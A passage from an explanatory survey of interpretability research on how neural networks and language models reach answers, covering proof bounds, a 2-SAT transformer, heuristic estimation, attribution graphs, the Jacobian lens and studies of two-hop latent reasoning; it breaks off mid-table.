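The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors. When Gross and colleagues simplified the complete attention pattern, the error was small. When they simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. For example, if a thousand parts of a network each contribute an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 32, but without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for 1,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors cancel.

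### A network that solves logic problems

A network trained on logic would seem the likeliest to reach its answers by deduction. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, tested this on a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of two statements to hold, and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For example, no assignment satisfies

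$$(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge (x_0 \vee \neg x_1) \wedge (\neg x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge (\neg x_0 \vee \neg x_1).$$

One way to prove this is by deduction. The first two clauses force $x_0$ to be true, because for either value of $x_1$, one of them holds only if $x_0$ is true. The last two force $x_0$ to be false in the same way, which is a contradiction. Another way is to check that each of the four assignments violates a clause.

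Palumbo and colleagues trained their two-layer transformer, which answers in a single token, on random problems with ten clauses and up to five variables. It was right on 99.76 per cent of unseen problems. They found that the first layer gathers the two statements of each clause into one place. In the second layer, only 34 of the MLP's 512 hidden units have any real effect, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". Each becomes active when particular assignments satisfy the problem, and strong activity in any one of them is enough to produce that answer. The network tries the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32, in parallel and answers "satisfiable" if one of them works.

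To check this account, Palumbo and colleagues set out four axioms. Two require the account's intermediate states to match the network's, and two require the network's answers to stay the same when the account's steps replace parts of the network. In each pair, one axiom applies to single stages and the other to everything up to a given stage, because small errors at separate stages can add up. The axioms allow a proportion of failures, which researchers estimate on test problems.

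The account of the first layer recovered the right clauses for every test problem, ignoring the order of the two statements in a clause. Substituting it for the layer changed about 4 per cent of the answers. The account of the hidden units was less exact. In its simplest version, each unit detects a fixed set of satisfying assignments, but a satisfying assignment sometimes lowers a unit's activity. This version got at least one of the 34 units wrong on about 31 per cent of problems, and a more complicated version learned by a program did so on 18 per cent.

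Yet when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the units with the simple version, only about 0.3 per cent of the answers changed, compared with 1.3 per cent for the complicated one. These results depended on setting the active units to an artificially high value. Without that step, the simple version changed 13.5 per cent of the answers. There is good evidence that the network enumerates assignments, but it is less certain how the 34 units divide them.

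Enumeration can prove a problem unsatisfiable by showing that every assignment fails. But the network only approximates enumeration, so none of its answers is guaranteed to be correct. Enumeration also scales badly, because the number of assignments doubles with each extra variable and passes a million at 20.

A transformer can nonetheless be built to deduce. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs one whose written steps provably match those of DPLL on every problem of a given size. DPLL is a standard procedure that gives a variable a value, follows the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction. Palumbo and colleagues instead examined a trained network that answers without writing out its steps.

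### Arguments that estimate instead of proving

Even without a short proof that errors cancel, it may be reasonable to expect that they do. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians make such guesses. When mathematicians know nothing about two events beyond their probabilities, they presume the events are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities.

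Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ and $x+2$ are independent, both are prime with probability of about $1/(\ln N)^2$, which gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. This number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though no one has proved it. The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic argument can be revised when someone notices a connection that it ignored.

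The presumption also applies to long calculations with no obvious pattern. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent random bits, the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent. A neural network is also a long calculation that nobody can follow in full. If we treat the thousand random errors from earlier as independent, their typical total is 32, whereas a proof would have to allow for 1,000.

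Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof to confirm a claim, the estimator always returns an estimate. They listed six properties it should have, including that its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given and should not change when irrelevant or repeated arguments are added. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also wanted its estimates to be robust to spurious arguments.

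Their list deliberately omits the property that a valid argument always improves an estimate, because they don't expect any estimator to have it. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimated number of twin primes. But the accepted figure, after all the known corrections, is only about 1.32 times the original estimate, so the doubled estimate is further off than the original. An explanation of a network that combined several true observations might mislead in the same way.

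In 2025, the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where this work began, narrowed its goal to something easier to measure. Its essay *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. It works badly for rare events, since a failure that happens once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a million. *Low probability estimation* states the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

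A single hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose its input $z$ follows the standard bell curve and its output is $\max(0, z)$. A short calculation gives the exact average output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. An average over 100 random inputs would typically miss it by about 0.06. In 2026, the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* did something similar for whole networks. It estimated the average output without running the network, and for wide networks the estimates were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

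However, the networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing that needed explaining. Trained networks are much harder. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The center says that even matching sampling on one of them, which has 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the extension to trained networks as work in progress.

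In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former researcher at the center objects that nobody knows how to decide which features of a network's behaviour deserve explanation or how much computation to use on each. The center plans to use a measure of explanation quality to decide this, but the critic thinks such a measure will be extremely hard to find. The objection is serious because a language model's behaviour reflects countless facts about the world, most of which are irrelevant to any particular question about the model. Trying to beat sampling at estimating an average output avoids the problem because the question is fixed in advance.

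### Neurons as reasons

Logic can enter an explanation without any guarantee at all. Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose treating each unit as a reason that counts for or against a proposition, such as "this image shows a 3". They choose a sample of situations, such as labelled images, and record the unit's activity in each. Every situation starts with some probability, which they multiply by $e$ to the power of the unit's activity there before rescaling the total to 1. The unit's strength as a reason for a proposition $A$ is

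$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\text{odds of } A \text{ afterwards}}{\text{odds of } A \text{ before}}.$$

Suppose the eight possible inputs to the payment network are equally likely situations, and let $A$ be the proposition that both managers have signed. $A$ holds in two of the eight, so its odds are 2 to 6. $h_1$ is 1 in those two situations and 0 in the others, which raises the odds to $2e$ to 6 and gives a strength of 0.5. $h_2$ is 1 in two situations where $A$ is false, which lowers the odds to 2 to $2e + 4$ and gives a strength of about −0.23.

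By this measure $h_2$ is a moderately strong reason against approval, even though switching it never changes an answer. The strengths also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling $h_1$ and halving its output weight leaves every score unchanged but raises the strength from 0.5 to 1.

Hornischer and Leitgeb test whether their measure predicts what the network does. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and took the 20 units in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. When they reversed and amplified the activity of these units, the network changed its answer every time for every digit except 1. In a harder test, they tried to make the network output a different digit by altering the 20 units that most favoured that digit. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

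The second result is better evidence, because a strong enough disturbance can push a network away from almost any answer. But the changes were large (five times the unit's activity in the harder test) and may have put the network in states that no real image would cause. The strengths also do not show how one unit's activity produces another's. The method is a quick way to find units worth investigating and provides a clear vocabulary for weighing evidence, but it does not produce a derivation.

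### Why the network has the weights it has

Every proof about a network takes its weights as premises. A proof that the payment network approves any payment with two signatures uses the fact that the weight on $h_1$ is 2, but it doesn't explain why the weight is 2 and not −2. That depends on the training data and how gradient descent adjusted the weights to fit them.

All 151 of Gross and colleagues' transformers use the same method of attending to the largest number and copying it. Separate proofs about each one's accuracy would not explain why they share this method. Similarly, an exact proof that the 2-SAT transformer enumerates assignments would not explain why training led it to enumerate instead of deducing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that enumeration is feasible with only five variables and that their network has the capacity for it. This is a plausible start to an explanation,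 but confirming it would require training similar networks on problems with more variables to see whether the method changes.

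## Chains of intermediate results inside a single pass

Researchers who want to identify the process behind an output, and not just prove something about it, have had the most success with questions that chain two facts. Someone completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A language model can give "Austin" as its next token without first writing "Texas". It may have combined the two facts internally, which is known as latent reasoning, or it may have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

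### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a method introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

The individual units in the model's MLP layers are hard to label, so the researchers trained a substitute for those layers. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers call the model with this substitute the "replacement model". It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt they copy the original's attention patterns and add correction terms for the remaining difference. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, but their size indicates how much the features leave out.

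An attribution graph then shows how the features influence one another on a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. In the payment network, the graph for the input (1, 1, 0) would have an edge of strength 2 from $h_1$ to the score, because $h_1$ is 1 and its weight is 2. It would have no edge from $h_2$, which is 0. Graphs for a language model are far too large to read, so the researchers delete nodes that matter little and group the rest by hand by meaning.

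In the graph for the Dallas sentence, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The two groups together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

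The researchers also replaced Claude's representation of Texas with that of California. They found the features that represent California by running the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing its representation of Texas would not have produced the capital of California.

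This is the same kind of test as the swaps in causal abstraction, but less strict. The researchers pushed the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal value, and some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger push than California did. Activity that strong may not occur when the model runs normally. But the researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not have adjusted the account to fit the results.

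It is much less certain how often a model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The cases they published come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that a large language model can chain two facts internally, but it provides almost none about what proportion of its answers the model produces this way.

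### Reading intermediate results with the Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs need a replacement model that takes a lot of compute to build. The logit lens needs only the model's own scoring step, but it assumes that middle layers represent things in the same way as the last layer. This assumption fails in earlier layers, where the output is often gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

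The correction is based on how much a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the vector after the last layer. The answer is a table of derivatives, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. It differs from one text to another, so Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

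Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. To read a vector $h_\ell$, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

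$W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token a score, and $\text{norm}$ is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the logit lens.

In the payment network, a small increase in $x_1$ at the input (1, 1, 0) raises $h_1$, and the score rises by twice the increase. At (0, 0, 1), the same increase leaves $h_1$ at 0 but lowers $h_2$, and the score rises by the amount of the increase. The average of the two effects is 1.5, which is wrong for both inputs, but its positive sign correctly indicates that the first manager's signature favours "yes". In a language model, averaging picks out patterns of activity that make a word more likely in general and reduces the influence of effects specific to one text. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction in the residual stream, and moving the vector along that direction makes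 the model more likely to produce the token, now or later.

The lens can reveal words that the model never writes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model answers only "8". Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly in a single step. They tracked the tokens 21, 42 and 49 through the layers, numbered from 0 to 100 regardless of model size. None of the three appears in about the first third of the layers. They then rise in the ranking together until about layer 71, where 21 reaches the top. The token 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the last few layers. A person would compute them in the same order. When the researchers overwrote activity at different depths, the layers that affected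 the answer matched those the lens had indicated.

The tuned lens, an earlier method of reading the layers, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip these intermediate steps and go straight to the answer, presumably because a translation that gives the answer early scores better than one that gives "spider".

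### Swapping spider for ant

A word may appear in a ranked list as a by-product of a calculation that doesn't use it. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another inside the residual stream and changed nothing else. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the residual stream vector is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The vector contains 3 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant", and 5 units in a direction that neither word uses, because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1) = (3.6, 0.8, 5). Swapping the amounts gives 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which changes the vector to (2.8, 2.4, 5).

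After a swap of this kind at every position in the text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6", the number of legs on an ant, instead of "8". This means that a later calculation used the swapped-in word as its input. Getting the model to say "ant" would have been unsurprising, because the lens directions are, by construction, directions that make it say certain words.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 two-fact prompts, replacing each intermediate result with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most probable next token. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Luck can't account for this, because each swap had to produce a particular new answer.

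A more serious doubt is that the direction for "spider" may already include a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds some of the direction for "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate results should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that it took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model apparently uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

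Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for activity that can be built from a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the residual stream, and they tested whether it is still responsible for most of an intermediate result's effect on the output. For each intermediate result, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply it through different clues, such as different descriptions of China, and subtracted the average over all intermediate results. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

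| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged activity | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder's effect, reflected in the 28 per cent, mostly disappears when the J-space cannot change. Later layers probably compute the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where the calculation uses it. Most of what the model represents about China on such a prompt seems to have little effect on the answer.

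The clearest case of a plan comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the last word of the second line by suppressing these features and activating one for "green", but this worked only at the line break. They found such plans in about half the poems they examined.

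Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find a similar plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to end the next line with "fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the plan, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the plan also affects what the model writes before the rhyme. Later passes can use an intermediate result like this because attention lets them read what the model computed at earlier positions.

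### Tasks that do not use these representations

Some uses of a fact depend on the J-space and others don't. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages without naming their language, then swapped the lens directions for that language and another. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and, asked for a famous author in the language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The lens ranked "Spanish" highly in all four tasks, so a word can appear in the readout even when the task doesn't depend on it.

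In other cases the relevant fact is missing from the readout. When Claude continues a passage with lines of about the same width, it breaks its own lines at roughly the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed the answer from "F" to "S" when Claude was asked for only the first letter of the count.

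They also removed the J-space almost entirely. At each position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say, so as not to block the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that chain facts fell almost to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and pick answers out of a passage about as well as before. But its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the damage was much smaller when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps held some of the intermediate results.

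Gurnee and colleagues interpret the difference as one between flexible and automatic processing, but they concede that they can't tell in advance which computations will use the J-space. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so the interesting evidence is which tasks do. Surprisingly, recalling a single fact in a short answer still works fairly well after the deletion, but answering trivia questions does not.

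### How far to trust the lens

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify things that have a single-token name. A phrase such as "prompt injection" (instructions to a model hidden inside other text) appears as two separate words. In an experiment with 16 kinds of question, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Some swaps may have failed because many concepts probably have no clear counterpart in the vocabulary. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't line up with the words for them.

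A ranked list also doesn't show how its items are related. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all near the top, a person can guess that the spider has eight legs, but the lens doesn't contain that relation. The same problem arises in distinguishing John's love for Mary from Mary's love for John. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model imposes a structure on these concepts that the lens misses. Some readouts make no sense to them, and they don't know whether the lens finds nothing in the first third of the layers because of how the model works or because the lens fails there. They also haven't identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

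Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers, working on models whose weights nobody else has, so outside checks are important. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the release of code for the method and a demonstration on models with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied both lenses to a spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller public model with 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "spider" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, and the readout then shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" became visible only after layer 26. This agrees with the original finding, but the Gemma experiment only read the activity and swapped nothing, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses "spider" to reach its answer.

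Anthropic also published invited reviews from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The review by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a public model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues had argued that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model.

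Dehaene and Naccache agree that it does in several respects, and they accept that it carries the intermediate values of multi-step reasoning. But they point out that its capacity of about 25 concepts is far above the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind, although they think many of the 25 are facets of a single idea. They also note that the model lacks the continuing, self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought in a human mind. These objections weaken the analogy with consciousness but not the evidence from the swaps, because a process can consist of real steps whether or not anything is conscious of them.

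### Why the order of the layers matters

A forward pass goes through the layers once, from first to last, which limits the chains of reasoning it can carry out. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain this limit in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model has to recall that the performer is John Lennon, and then that Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono. Research suggests that transformers store a fact mostly in the MLP parts of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact about "Imagine" is in layer 10 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 20. The model can then retrieve "Lennon" at layer 10 and use it at layer 20. If the facts are the other way round, the model retrieves "Lennon" only at layer 20, after the pass has already gone through the layer that stores the marriage.

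Attention doesn't remove the limit, since a layer can read only what lower layers have already computed at other positions. A model can get past the limit by writing out the intermediate result. Once it writes "John Lennon", the next pass starts at the first layer with the name in its input, so the model can look up his marriage wherever that fact is stored.

If a model stored its facts at random depths, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues expect at least half, since a model may store some facts in more than one place. They then tested how well models combine facts in practice.

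### When a model knows both facts and cannot combine them

Questions about real people are poor tests of latent reasoning, because the training data may contain the answer to the whole question. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by making up facts about 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They trained four models, including the small public model Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn how to chain the facts. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 sets.

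The models learned the individual facts and answered most of the combined questions correctly if they could first write out the name of the spouse. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure in full, the loss on the right answers was almost the same as on answers drawn at random from the test set, so knowing both facts had not helped them.

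To chain two facts in a single pass, a model must store them in the right order, but that isn't sufficient. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama's lower layers only on the marriages and its higher layers only on the birthplaces, which put each pair of facts in the right order. Accuracy remained close to chance. They also added a training reward for representing the spouse's name at layer 10. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones.

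Llama did better when it saw the two facts together. If the marriage and the birthplace always appeared in the same training document, it answered some of the combined questions without writing out any intermediate steps. It also answered some when the prompt contained both facts among ten sets of irrelevant ones. In the same-document case, though, it may not have chained the facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that repeatedly sees "Russ" followed later by "Showing" may learn to associate the two directly, without needing Hay.

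The most convincing success combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it already knowing who created Scala. It recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent. It answered questions that required both facts correctly about 20 per cent of the time, far above chance. Because the woman was invented, the model couldn't have memorised the answer. But if it had always combined the facts it could recall, its accuracy should have been close to 65 per cent.

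Balesni and colleagues suspected that the trouble arises because the intermediate result has two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. The internal pattern suited to producing a name may not be one the model can use to look up facts. They did not test this idea directly, and they could not use it to explain why one real fact should make such a difference.

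Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a network small enough to study in detail. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one symbol to another through a relation, as "spouse" links Russ to Hay. The training data also included 273,600 questions that chain two facts. The researchers left 2,000 of the facts out of these questions, so the network learned them only as single facts. They then tested it on new chains of four kinds.

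| Starting fact | Finishing fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training chains | Used in training chains | Perfect in the end | 100% |
| Learned only as a single fact | Used in training chains | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in training chains | Learned only as a single fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only as a single fact | Learned only as a single fact | Near chance | 84% |

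The standard network succeeded only when the finishing fact had been the last step of some chain during training. The starting fact did not need to have been part of any chain.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to locate the intermediate result, which is present by layer 5. They replaced the activity representing a symbol at that layer with the activity for the same symbol from a different fact. Early in training, this usually ruined the answer, which suggests that the network represented the same symbol differently depending on which fact it came from. Later the replacement stopped affecting the answer, and accuracy on new chains rose at the same time. So the lower layers eventually produce a stable version of the intermediate result, and the failures must come from the layers above.

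Their account is easiest to follow with the example of Russ and Hay, although their own network used only symbols. Suppose the network learns the single fact that Hay was born in Showing. It receives "Hay" and "born in" as input and has computed "Showing" by layer 5, so the upper layers learn only to turn this result into an output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers compute "Hay", and the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They have never done that for Hay, because the lower layers have always done this lookup.

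Two experiments support this account. In the first, a simple linear formula predicts the final layer's activity from the activity at layer 5. It is almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only translate a finished result. It does much worse for chains, so the upper layers must be doing something more complicated there. In the second, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the 2,000 excluded facts, using the internal patterns for the symbol and the relation as input instead of the symbols themselves. This training included no chains, yet accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially.

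The account also fits most of what Balesni and colleagues found. Neither the birthplaces in their test questions nor those they forced into higher layers had ever been the last step of a chain in training. Real facts, such as who created Scala, are different because a model's training data probably includes many texts in which such a fact completes a longer inference. A model that could routinely recall and combine any two facts would be the kind of system that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered necessary for thought. The standard network falls short because whether it can use a fact depends on the position in which it has used the fact before.

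That comparison extrapolates from a small network, and nobody has examined GPT-4o's internals to see whether its upper layers have the same limitation. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. When Balesni and colleagues compared models on questions about real people and places, the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps appeared to narrow as models got larger, although they warn that some of the improvement may be memorisation.

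Based on this diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues built a looped network, whose top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so it goes through the same layers twice. A fact the network has learned on the first time through is then available on the second. This forces the network to represent a symbol it has worked out much as it represents one it has read. The similarity between the two patterns for an intermediate result was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped network, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

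Looped networks trained on sentences about real facts from the database Wikidata did worse on the two hard kinds of chain. They got 74 to 79 per cent right when only the first fact had appeared in a chain during training, and 62 to 66 per cent when neither fact had.

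## Answers reached without a chain of steps

A model can answer a two-fact question correctly without working out the intermediate fact. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could work out that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But texts about Johansson often mention the United States, and the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. These associations could make "United States" the most probable next token even if nothing inside the model represents 1984.

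On this rival account, a model adds up many partial cues and the answer with the highest total wins. If $c_i(x)$ is the strength of cue $i$ on the input $x$, and $w_i(a)$ is how much that cue favours the answer $a$, then

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, w_i(a).$$

Every transformer computes its final scores as a sum of contributions, so writing a score as a sum doesn't show that the model reached its answer without a chain of steps. The cues must also be largely independent, so that none needs the result of another. In a chain, each step takes an earlier result as its input, which is why replacing Texas with California changed the capital that Claude named. Removing an independent cue only takes away the points it added. Suppose Johansson's name adds 1 point to "United States" and 0.2 to "France", and the wording of the question adds 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. "United States" wins by 1.8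 to 0.8, and it would still win with either cue alone.

Adding up cues also differs from memorising answers, because a cue applies to many questions rather than one. A model with enough cues can therefore answer questions that were not in its training data. But the same cues can lead to wrong answers. If Johansson had been born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, both cues would still favour "United States".

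### Shortcuts in questions that chain facts

Researchers say a model takes a shortcut when it reaches an answer without using the linking fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how often models combine two facts when shortcuts are unlikely to help. They built 7,232 questions from Wikidata, removing any whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training data. Because most companies don't publish their training data, the researchers instead searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and dropped a question if any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the last. They also dropped questions in which a name gives the link away, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

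As a check for lucky guesses, each model also answered the same question with details removed, such as a version that said only "the person" where the original named Johansson. If the model still gave the right answer, the question didn't count for that model. Answers in which the model wrote out the linking entity first didn't count either.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the combined questions for which a model knew both single facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4 per cent of them correctly, and GPT-4o answered 7.6 per cent. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 92.8 per cent correctly. Without the precautions against shortcuts, the average score across models was about three times higher. In an earlier test set, the first and last entities of 85 per cent of the questions appeared together in a single public corpus.

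The overall score is low, but accuracy varied greatly with the kind of linking entity. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6 per cent right and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent. When it was a year, they got 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. About 96 per cent of the questions link through a year, so the overall score mostly reflects those. Only 166 questions link through a country, but the high scores on them are unlikely to be luck, because most ask for a national anthem or a numerical country code, which are hard to guess.

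Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together or in combination more often in training texts than facts about years do. Many texts go from a person to a country and then to something about the country, but few go from someone's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate. This fits the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained, which could use a fact as the last step of a chain only if that fact had been the last step of other chains during training. In Mistral 7B, a public model, the linking entity was also readable more often in country questions than in year questions.

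OLMo 7B allows a stricter check, because its developers published all of its training data in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions that each combine two facts, where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although it had never seen the first and last entities together. In 12 cases it learned both facts before the combined answer. So a model can combine facts it learned separately, but this one seldom did.

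Other researchers have found shortcuts inside models. Pan and colleagues describe work by Ju and others on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. An edit should also change the answers to multi-step questions that rely on the edited fact, but it often doesn't. Ju and others traced many of these failures to units that connect the first entity in the chain directly to the last.

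### When the answer is readable before the links

If a model works through a chain from layer to layer, the linking entities should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions that chain two, three or four facts. They used Llama 3 8B and an older public model, GPT-J-6B, and analysed the questions for which a model got both the combined answer and each individual fact right. To read a vector, they copied it into a second prompt that has the model describe a named entity, and checked which entity it described.

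They took readings at two places in the question, the last token of the subject (the person or thing the chain starts from) and the last token of the whole question. For four-fact questions, the average earliest layers at which each entity became readable were:

| Entity | Llama 3, at the subject | Llama 3, at the end | GPT-J, at the subject | GPT-J, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linking entity | 5.6 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
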